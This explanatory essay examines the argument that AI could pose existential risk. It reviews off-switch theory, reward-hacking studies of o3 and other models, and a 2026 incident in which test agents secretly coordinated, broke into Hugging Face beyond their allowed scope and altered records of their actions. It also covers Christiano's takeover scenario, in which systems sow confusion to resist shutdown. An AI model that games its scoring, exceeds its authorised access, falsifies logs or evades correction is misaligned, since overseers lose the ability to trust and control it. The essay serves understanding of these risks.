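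Sven Neth, who criticised the theorem about omitted attributes, gives two further reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). A machine might not value learning what people want, and even if it does, it might not be certain that deferring will teach it their actual preferences. The off-switch game assumes a robot that maximises expected value, which free information can never lower. Under some other decision rules, such as certain forms of risk aversion, an agent can prefer not to learn something. The second reason applies even to a robot that maximises expected value, as the calculation with error rate $e$ illustrates.

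Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the robot in their game can learn about the plan's value only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. If its investigation led to the wrong decision with probability $r$, this option would be worth $8 - 12r$, so the robot would prefer it to deferring whenever it expected to make fewer mistakes than the human. A machine that had read everything people have written about their values might well expect that. People would lose little by letting the machine decide if it were right about this, but they would be unable to switch it off if it were wrong.

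Greater capability could weaken a machine's incentive to defer to people in two ways. As the machine learns more about people, it becomes more confident in its plans, so it will defer only if people make fewer mistakes in judging them. But its plans also become harder to judge, so people make more mistakes. A manager can tell whether a robot should move a box, but she may do little better than chance when judging a million-line change to power grid software. Other machines might reduce the second effect by helping her check the plan, but she would then depend on their objectives too.

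It is also unclear how developers would build such a machine. The robot in the game has explicit probabilities that its designers can set. A language model has no such setting, so its developers can only train it to behave as if it were uncertain about what people want. As with the CoinRun agent, that training might not generalize, and the model could defer to people in the situations that came up in training but not in others.

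Some researchers would prefer a machine that accepts correction whatever it believes about its plan. Nate Soares and his co-authors call an agent that lets people switch it off *corrigible*. In a 2015 paper, they tried to adjust an agent's objective so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result they achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist correction, but also no reason to protect people's ability to correct it. If a routine update disconnected the switch, the agent would have no reason to tell anyone.

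## What trained and deployed systems have shown

The theorems describe ideal agents, and the off-switch game describes a robot that nobody has built, so real systems can test some steps of the existential argument more directly. They provide a lot of evidence about whether machines pursue proxies and whether they recognise they are doing it, but hardly any about catastrophe.

### Arguing from current cases

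In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) asks what the failures of existing systems imply about much more capable ones. One of his cases is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Its reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that pursuing a high score would make the agent race. Instead, it circled endlessly in one spot, crashing into another boat and a wall, because this earned more points than racing. The other case is the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had used human feedback to make it truthful and inoffensive, but it still made things up, and users could get it to make racist remarks by asking it to play a role.

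To count these cases as misalignment, Dung has to show that the systems could have done better. A chess program that keeps losing may be trying to win but playing badly. He points out that finishing a boat race is no harder than finding the loop, and that a less skilled agent might never have found the loop and so would have raced as intended. Small changes to a prompt often improved a language model's answers, which suggests that the model already had the ability. The argument is stronger for the boat than for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT insisted that 47 was larger than 64, it closely resembled the losing chess program, and Dung accepts that misalignment and lack of ability can't always be separated cleanly.

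Dung infers that misalignment tends to be hard to predict and fix, that it can arise under quite different training methods, that it makes systems less useful, and that some degree of it is the normal result of machine learning. Greater capability would reduce some of these problems. A system that generalises better may learn more from human feedback, and companies have less reason to release a product that doesn't do what they want. But people would find it harder to judge the work of a more capable system, which would also be better at finding loopholes. If it understood that it was in training, it might behave well only until people could no longer correct it. Dung concludes that if developers build such systems in the next few decades, aligning them might be very difficult.

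An obvious objection is that a boat going round in circles tells us very little about human extinction. How much it tells us depends on how surprising it would be if the existential argument were wrong. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that the argument is right and $E$ for some piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not } H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not } H)}.$$

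Suppose someone gives the argument a 10% chance of being right, and thinks silly failures like the boat's are 95% likely if it is right and 80% likely if it is wrong. Seeing such a failure should raise her estimate only to just under 12%. A longer list of similar failures would add little, because flawed objectives lead to silly behaviour whether or not they would ever lead to disaster. She would learn more from evidence on questions where the two sides make different predictions, such as whether systems cheat knowingly, whether they keep cheating as they improve, and how far they will go.

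### Cheating that the model recognises

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) what several models did when they were supposed to be writing software or doing AI research. Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. It wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned it, and that also stopped the software from measuring the time properly.

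How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR caught it cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one of those problems it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this was partly because the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, and partly because the problems were harder. These figures may be too low, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

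After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably said that it had done what the user wanted, so it often recognised cheating, but not always. METR then added instructions to the prompt of one task and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. That is a difference of three runs and could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs (70%).

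This is direct evidence for the argument's second step, that understanding what people want doesn't by itself make a machine do it. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, but a model like o3 can describe what its designers want and why cheating is wrong, and will say that it would never cheat. METR considered whether the model sees such tasks as a game in which clever tricks are welcome. That may be true in some cases, but it is harder to accept where the prompt explicitly asked the model not to cheat. People who took the same tests could earn money for a high score, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

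METR's tests didn't reward o3 for its score. The model had presumably learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward, and kept cheating on tests that resembled its training. The CoinRun agent similarly kept running to the right after the coin had moved. Fixing the scoring of a particular test therefore wouldn't remove o3's tendency to cheat.

In 2025 METR considered the cheating "relatively benign (if annoying)". It was easy to spot, because the programs usually failed in obvious ways and the model openly described what it was doing. METR could think of situations in which such cheating would cause serious harm, but found them rather contrived.

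Reward hacking continued in 2026, sometimes in odd forms. MIRI describes an OpenAI reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of those models' answers to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively. The error was harmless, but nobody had intended it and optimisation amplified it, much as the first and third steps of the argument describe.

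METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a more serious finding from a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. A machine-written summary of the same study, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, puts cheating at 16% or more of successful runs on tasks of at least eight hours. Even if that second-hand figure is accurate, comparing it with the 0.7% from 2025 wouldn't show a trend, because the tasks were much longer and the figure excludes failed runs. It does suggest that greater capability alone hadn't eliminated cheating.

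### Whether cheating spreads

Cheating on a programming test does little damage, but two experiments from 2025 found that learning to cheat can change how a model behaves in general, which matters more.

Taylor and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), collected more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained several language models to imitate them. The models then cheated in new settings, for instance by preferring graders who knew less. One of them, GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It fantasised about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down.

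These models had copied cheating that the researchers wrote for them, whereas a model in ordinary training has to discover cheating for itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to ordinary training in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned, and attempt sabotage, including of the experiment's code. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

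That last result weakens some of the reassurance people drew from GPT-4. Barnett was optimistic largely because language models answer questions and follow requests sensibly. In Anthropic's experiment, the model's good behavior in conversation was a poor guide to what it would do when given tools and a long task.

The researchers also found a simple way to reduce the spread. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking the rules learns to be a rule-breaker in general, whereas a model that has permission learns only a way of doing one kind of task. If so, the same reward for the same behaviour can have quite different effects on a model, depending on how it interprets the behaviour.

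This is good news because the remedy takes almost no effort, but it doesn't stop the cheating itself. In both experiments, the researchers made sure the models knew how to cheat, so the results show that cheating can spread to worse behaviour, but not how often this happens in normal development.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program with a particular weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. It reports that the instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the intended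 weakness.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and some that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they got into its internal systems and obtained some private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

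Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to fool the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. They had no interest in harming Hugging Face. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this was the main motive. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues, who had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

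OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. They worked for days to satisfy a check that existed only in their reasoning, which complicates the picture of a machine that maximises its reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a company that patches the real scorer after every failure, but such a company could not control what an agent believes about the scorer.

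In the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recorded that the attack was outside their task, and that none concluded it was allowed. One agent decided to continue after writing, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents might not even have considered their actions cheating, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on his company's own inquiry said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the second claim better than the first.

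OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes several agents that called the attack unethical and refused to join. Other objections were strange. One agent asked the board whether it could use access it had gained through a hacked system to email a dataset's owner, and another vetoed the email as manipulation. But objections rarely changed what agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A search of the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

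The incident also provides a partial test of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents in the analysis, 66 had a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared computing resources, which they thought would be useful to the group, roughly as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The prediction that agents would try to preserve themselves fit less well. Agents repeatedly agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their own run, because the results would help the others. One agent with plenty of budget left hesitated, then decided that sacrificing itself was rational because its own chances were already so poor.

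This fits the coffee argument well, in which staying in operation matters only as a means to a goal. Here the goal had become one that other agents could carry on. It fits less well with a general survival drive. The cooperation may also have an ordinary cause. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes those habits carried over to agents meant to work alone.

Stronger optimisation seems to have played a part too. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training reinforced this behaviour. The agents mainly responsible for the incident also reasoned at the greatest length. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The failures were therefore concentrated among the most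 persistent agents and the tasks they were least likely to solve honestly. Pan and colleagues had seen more capable agents exploit flawed rewards in simulations, but in this incident the agents' behaviour affected a real company.

People stopped the agents, but slowly. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using an improvised message board, but the people who handled the later security incident didn't know what this meant. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July there was a new board. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were already gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters.

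OpenAI hadn't switched on monitoring that it already used elsewhere, so the delay didn't require a machine to resist correction. The company says the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the agents were also making correction harder. At least a fifth of those in the dataset showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain some false output as a result. The examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests meant for the automated scorer, and the agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people. But investigators rely on the same records, so a method that fooled the scorer would have misled them too.

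### Two readings of the same event

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees the incident as close to a small version of an AI takeover. In lectures giving his own views, he argues that it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents escaped their restrictions, organised themselves, gathered resources and ended up in control of the cluster running their tests. The main differences were that they didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and manipulate to get them, and that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

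The economist Daron Acemoglu draws nearly the opposite lesson. In Social Europe, he writes that he sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. In his view, companies relentlessly optimise their models for narrow measures such as user approval, completed tasks and test results, which produces what he calls "distorted intelligence". He suspects that each round of training for a particular measure adds an ability but may also distort the model's behaviour elsewhere, though he admits that nobody can be sure. He likens the models to a car with an impressive engine and faulty brakes, whereas others see a supercar that wants to take the wheel. He recommends measures that are harder to game, and models that do one clearly defined kind of work.

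Acemoglu and Christiano agree on the first and third steps of the existential argument. Acemoglu argues that a system strongly optimised for a poor proxy will do things nobody wanted. Without adequate controls, such a system is dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. He disagrees with Christiano about the later steps because he expects better training and monitoring to keep the failures within bounds.

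The incident conflicts somewhat with each of their views. Acemoglu compares current models to a brittle house of cards that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it, but these agents kept up an organised campaign for days under extreme demands. He also proposes specialised models, yet the agents caused a broad problem even though their task was narrow and had a simple measure of success. He could fairly answer that the agents ran on a general model, so nobody has tested his proposal.

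The difficulty for Christiano is that the incident lacked the elements that define a takeover. Using some of the same methods doesn't mean the agents would go on to attempt one. The most important unknown is whether they would have treated people as obstacles if people had stood in their way. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of its three authors, gave her personal opinion on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought there might not be another.

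By the earlier calculation, the incident is much stronger evidence than the boat race, because fewer people who rejected the argument would have predicted it. In 2025 even METR thought serious harm from reward hacking was rather contrived. Thirteen months later, agents that were trying to cheat on a test broke into another company. The incident supports the claim that small failures can grow with capability, but it can't show that they will keep growing until nobody can stop them.

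### How well current models behave, and how they fail

The Hugging Face incident involved an unusual model in unusual conditions, and most people's experience of AI is nothing like it. Eight months earlier, in November 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who worked on its experiment with cheating, wrote that he considered current models mostly well aligned. He remained very worried about later ones, because he expected the hard part of the problem to come with systems whose work people can't judge and which developers train on long tasks in the outside world. The incident is compatible with his assessment, since the agents were doing long tasks in the setting that worried him.

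After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, without changing the model itself. This suggests that the goals a model pursues depend heavily on its setting, which is hard to reconcile with the single fixed goal of a paperclip maximiser. But a low rate helps less when agents can copy each other. One agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others were using its discovery within hours.

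Another reason for doubt is that capable models might fail at random. A machine that makes unpredictable mistakes can do damage, but it won't steadily pursue the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains on average, and variance is the scatter around that average. In the simplest case,

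$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Suppose an agent should spend £100. If it spends £120 every time, its average squared error is 400, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it spends £80 half the time and £120 the other half, the average squared error is still 400, but it all comes from variance, so the incoherence is 1. The first agent behaves as if it had a slightly different goal, while the second is erratic.

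Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, it counts against the fourth and fifth steps of the argument, since disempowering humanity would presumably take a long series of actions that all serve the same goal.

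The agents in the Hugging Face incident were erratic too. They ignored each other's requests to pause, got in the way of each other's work and confidently announced patterns that didn't exist. One noted that they had drifted away from their original task. Yet hundreds of them worked for days toward the same goal of fooling the scorer. A group can be more consistent than its members when it keeps only what works. If each agent had only a 1% chance of finding a way forward, the chance that at least one in 700 would find it is 99.9%, and the rest could then start from there. Measuring one model's incoherence on one task therefore doesn't show how coherent many cooperating copies would be.

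It also matters how well developers can repair the failures they find. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research, had mitigated ten alignment failures chosen for the purpose. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was expanding the part of its training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which addresses one cause of the incident. Both are evidence against the argument's last step, because they suggest that people, with AI help, could correct mistakes about as fast as they find them.

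A failure has to be found before it can be repaired, and some repairs make failures harder to find. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor can't see. It recommended using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them, without punishing the model. The ten failures in Anthropic's report had already been identified. A harder test would be to hide a failure in a model and see whether the automated researchers could find it without being told what to look for.

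## How a catastrophe could unfold and how likely it is judged to be

Christiano told reporters in October 2026 that the Hugging Face incident and others like it had caused "very small-scale harms". In the same interview (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*), he added that similar failures might do irreversible harm if the systems were very powerful and had trained on a broader range of tasks. A lot would have to happen between the small harms and the irreversible ones, and researchers have described that process in two quite different ways.

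In one account, AI systems that pursue high scores take control by hacking and deception, perhaps within a few years. In the other, people gradually lose control without a takeover, as companies and governments hand more and more of their work to machines that pursue measurable targets.

### A sudden takeover

Christiano described the sudden version in the AI Safety Foundation's *Hinton Lectures*, three public talks in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including a president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover would not have to kill anyone, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He introduced an earlier talk on the subject, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023),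 as "a little bit on the crazier end".

Paul Christiano's scenario starts with developers who penalise the cheating they catch in training. He expects some agents to respond by hiding their cheating better, and eventually to regard the restrictions and the people who impose them as obstacles, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, a report on the first lecture.

An agent in that position has a reason to reduce human interference in general. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying such systems would prefer people to be distracted, or to depend on tools the systems had already hacked. In his account, they could take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, and each gain would make the next one easier.

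A government that noticed could try to shut the systems down. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that the systems would respond by creating confusion and setting people with conflicting goals against each other. An ordinary person might not know whether to blame AI, a government abusing AI, or the technology companies. In its report on the second lecture, BetaKit (2026) also mentions that anyone who gave up AI would run risks while rivals kept using it.

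All this requires systems much more capable than the July agents. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains why he thinks such systems could arrive soon. If AI systems take over AI research completely, their improvements would produce more and better AI researchers. The field could then make more algorithmic progress within six months than it has since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He is very unsure when full automation will come and thinks it could take from several months to several years.

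The July incident is evidence for the early part of this story. But according to the summary that 80,000 Hours published with Christiano's lectures, the incident mainly lacked agents that saw people as obstacles and wanted to take over completely. The story depends on both of those things from the hijacked company onwards, so the incident isn't evidence for that more frightening part.

Whether an agent would go further depends partly on its goal. If its goal is full marks on today's test, it can stop once it controls the computer that does the scoring. If its goal is to keep its score high for as long as possible, anybody who might reset that computer is a threat. Suppose people have a 10% chance of resetting it in any given year, so that the high score lasts ten years on average. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would make the score last a thousand years on average. A far-sighted agent would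 therefore gain a hundredfold from disempowering those people, while a short-sighted one would gain almost nothing. It isn't obvious which of these goals an agent would learn from being rewarded for high scores.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other ways the story could end well. The system might decide against a takeover because of its consequences or risks, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. Mowshowitz still finds it plausible that a system would take over the world, if only to protect its control of the scoring. He suspects that many people disagree with Christiano at an earlier step, the claim that humanity might find it hard to recover from a Hugging Face-style incident involving much more capable models.

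The sudden route needs all five steps of the argument, the last in its most demanding form. The machines have to resist correction and beat people who are trying hard to stop them, not just people who are slow or careless.

### A slow loss of control

Christiano described the slow route in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. Its first part begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error can't be used to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps far more with persuading Bob than with helping him decide.

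Christiano expects the same imbalance to spread through society. Companies use AI to raise profits, at first by making things people want and later by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and discouraging people from complaining. Legislators pass laws that appear to solve problems. Investors who want to do good with their profits are surrounded by advisers skilled at making them feel that they have.

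For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system becomes more complicated, they need machines to help with this too, and those machines also work towards something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano called this outcome "going out with a whimper". Suppose a public service's official score rises by 5% a year while the real service gets 2% worse. After 30 years the score has more than quadrupled and the service is 45% worse, but there was no obvious year in which to raise the alarm.

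*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues (2025), identifies a different cause. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. When AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

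Each loss also makes the others harder to reverse. People would normally ask the government to restrain companies that had stopped serving them. But if the government gets most of its revenue from those companies' AI systems, it has good reason to listen to the companies instead. Any company or country that kept people in charge would risk falling behind the rest.

The slow route depends much less on the machines' own goals. It needs the first step, since the institutions' targets differ from what people want, and the third, since AI pursues those targets harder than human staff could. It hardly needs the second, because the machines might do exactly what their owners ask. A police chief can know that complaints aren't the same as crime and still reward a system for reducing complaints. Showing that machines will obey therefore wouldn't remove this danger. The fifth step requires only that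 people fail to agree on a correction or no longer have the power to impose it, even if no machine resists them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a risk beyond misspecification. People could lose their bargaining power even if every AI system had a perfect description of its owner's wishes, because those wishes would conflict and most people would own little that anyone else needed.

An obvious objection to the slow route is that people with very capable and obedient assistants could ask them what was going wrong and how to fix it. This objection is strong against Christiano's version if at least some assistants give honest advice instead of advice that scores well on customer satisfaction. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' version, because even if an honest assistant told a citizen exactly how the state was neglecting her, she might have no bargaining power left.

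The slow route also leaves much more time for correction. Voters might use their power while they still have it, for example to give everyone a share in the income from AI. It's also less clear that a slow decline would end in an existential catastrophe. People might end up rich and comfortable but politically irrelevant. Readers will disagree about whether that would be a drastic loss of humanity's prospects or only a disappointing outcome, and it would count as an existential catastrophe only if people could never regain control.

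### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk. He considered systems that could outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that could plan using a good understanding of the world. He split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

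| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
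| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two stages concern whether anyone builds the systems. Someone who regards both as certain and accepts the other four figures gets about 10% rather than 5%. Much of that difference therefore reflects uncertainty in 2021 about technology and economics, not about whether the machines would behave as intended.

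In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising both of the 40% figures to 57%, and leaving the rest unchanged, would be enough to double the total to 10.4%. Few people could explain why they believe 40% rather than 57% on such a question, so the result is less precise than it looks.

Nate Soares, who reviewed the report, objected that its method encouraged what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with a small product almost regardless of the evidence. People are reluctant to say 98%, for example, and anyone who never goes above 80% can't get more than about 26% from six stages, however strong the case is. When estimating the later stages, they may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already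 done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, many reassuring assumptions have failed, and the estimated chance that things get worse should reflect that.

A list of stages can also leave out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's list is about systems that seek power, so it doesn't cover most of the slow route. Soares prefers to describe survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needed four, each with an 80% chance of going right if the earlier ones had, humanity would have a 41% chance of surviving.

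This example shows that an author can get a low number for almost anything, survival as well as catastrophe, by listing what it requires. Multiplying the probabilities is sound as long as each one assumes the earlier stages have happened, and a person who refuses to divide up the problem still has to guess the total. Dividing it up at least shows where people disagree. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave totals that ranged from far below 1% to more than 70%, with Soares near the top.

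### What Christiano's numbers mean

Christiano has given several figures, and news reports have sometimes mixed them up. In the first Hinton Lecture, he said that if people built AI as quickly as possible and in the easiest way, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real probability was much lower, because developers would not go as fast as possible. El Diario de Sonora left out the condition and reported a coin flip as his estimate for the next few years.

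Christiano's September statement gives lower figures without that condition. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, "all things considered". The Argentine news site Infobae reported these figures alongside the coin flip, with its condition. The table compares his figures with others.

| Who and when | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
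|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | 2070 | None | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | The same | Three years | None | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None stated | Fastest and easiest development | About 50% |

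Christiano's figures are compatible. Suppose the fastest path carried a 50% risk over the next three years and a more careful path carried 5%. A total risk of 15% would then mean a 22% chance that developers took the fastest path. Other combinations would also give 15%. The September figures also imply that the danger grows. If nothing goes wrong in the first year, the remaining two years carry a risk of about 11%, or nearly 6% a year.

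His later remarks are harder to compare with the September figure of 4%. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying in November that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". By ratio, 4% already fits that description, since it is four times as large as 1% and only two and a half times smaller than 10%. He probably did become more worried. Infobae reports that his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen in two months from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

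Christiano thought the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers pressed on at full speed. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also summarises him as believing that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. As a rough check, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and exactly even odds of controlling it would put the risk at about 17%. Developers would presumably combine several approaches, which could lower the risk, but Christiano also hopes that AI systems will work out the solution during the acceleration, which leaves a lot to be done in that period.

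In the lecture, he told the audience that for most of them an AI accident was the most likely way they would die. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so taken literally, the remark means that most of the audience had a better than one-in-four chance of eventually dying this way. The chance of a takeover would have to be higher still, since people might survive one. This doesn't contradict his figure of 15% over three years, because he also said that much of the risk lies further ahead, but the three-year figure alone doesn't support the remark.

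Christiano calls all these numbers subjective. He says that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, and that the September figures show roughly how big he thinks the problem is. The figures fit together, which shows that his opinions are consistent but is very little evidence that they are true.

His views have also changed less than the headlines suggest. In 2023, Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted him as giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died, rising to perhaps 50% shortly after AI reached human level. The main change since then is that he now expects the dangerous systems much sooner.

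Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, which draws on Business Insider, reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. Human extinction is a much narrower outcome than loss of control, so Hubinger may be more pessimistic than Christiano. AI researcher Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term.

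### Katja Grace's counterarguments

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, examines the case for such numbers in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). She presents her points as gaps in the argument and doesn't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

One gap in the argument concerns how far a machine's values would have to differ from human values to cause a catastrophe. Grace points out that human values cover a region rather than a single point, because people would probably still disagree after a great deal of reflection. A machine whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than a stranger who got to decide the future, and a machine just outside it might not be much worse. Like Garfinkel, she thinks machine learning may get close enough to human values, since image generators draw convincing faces without leaving out features such as the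 nose.

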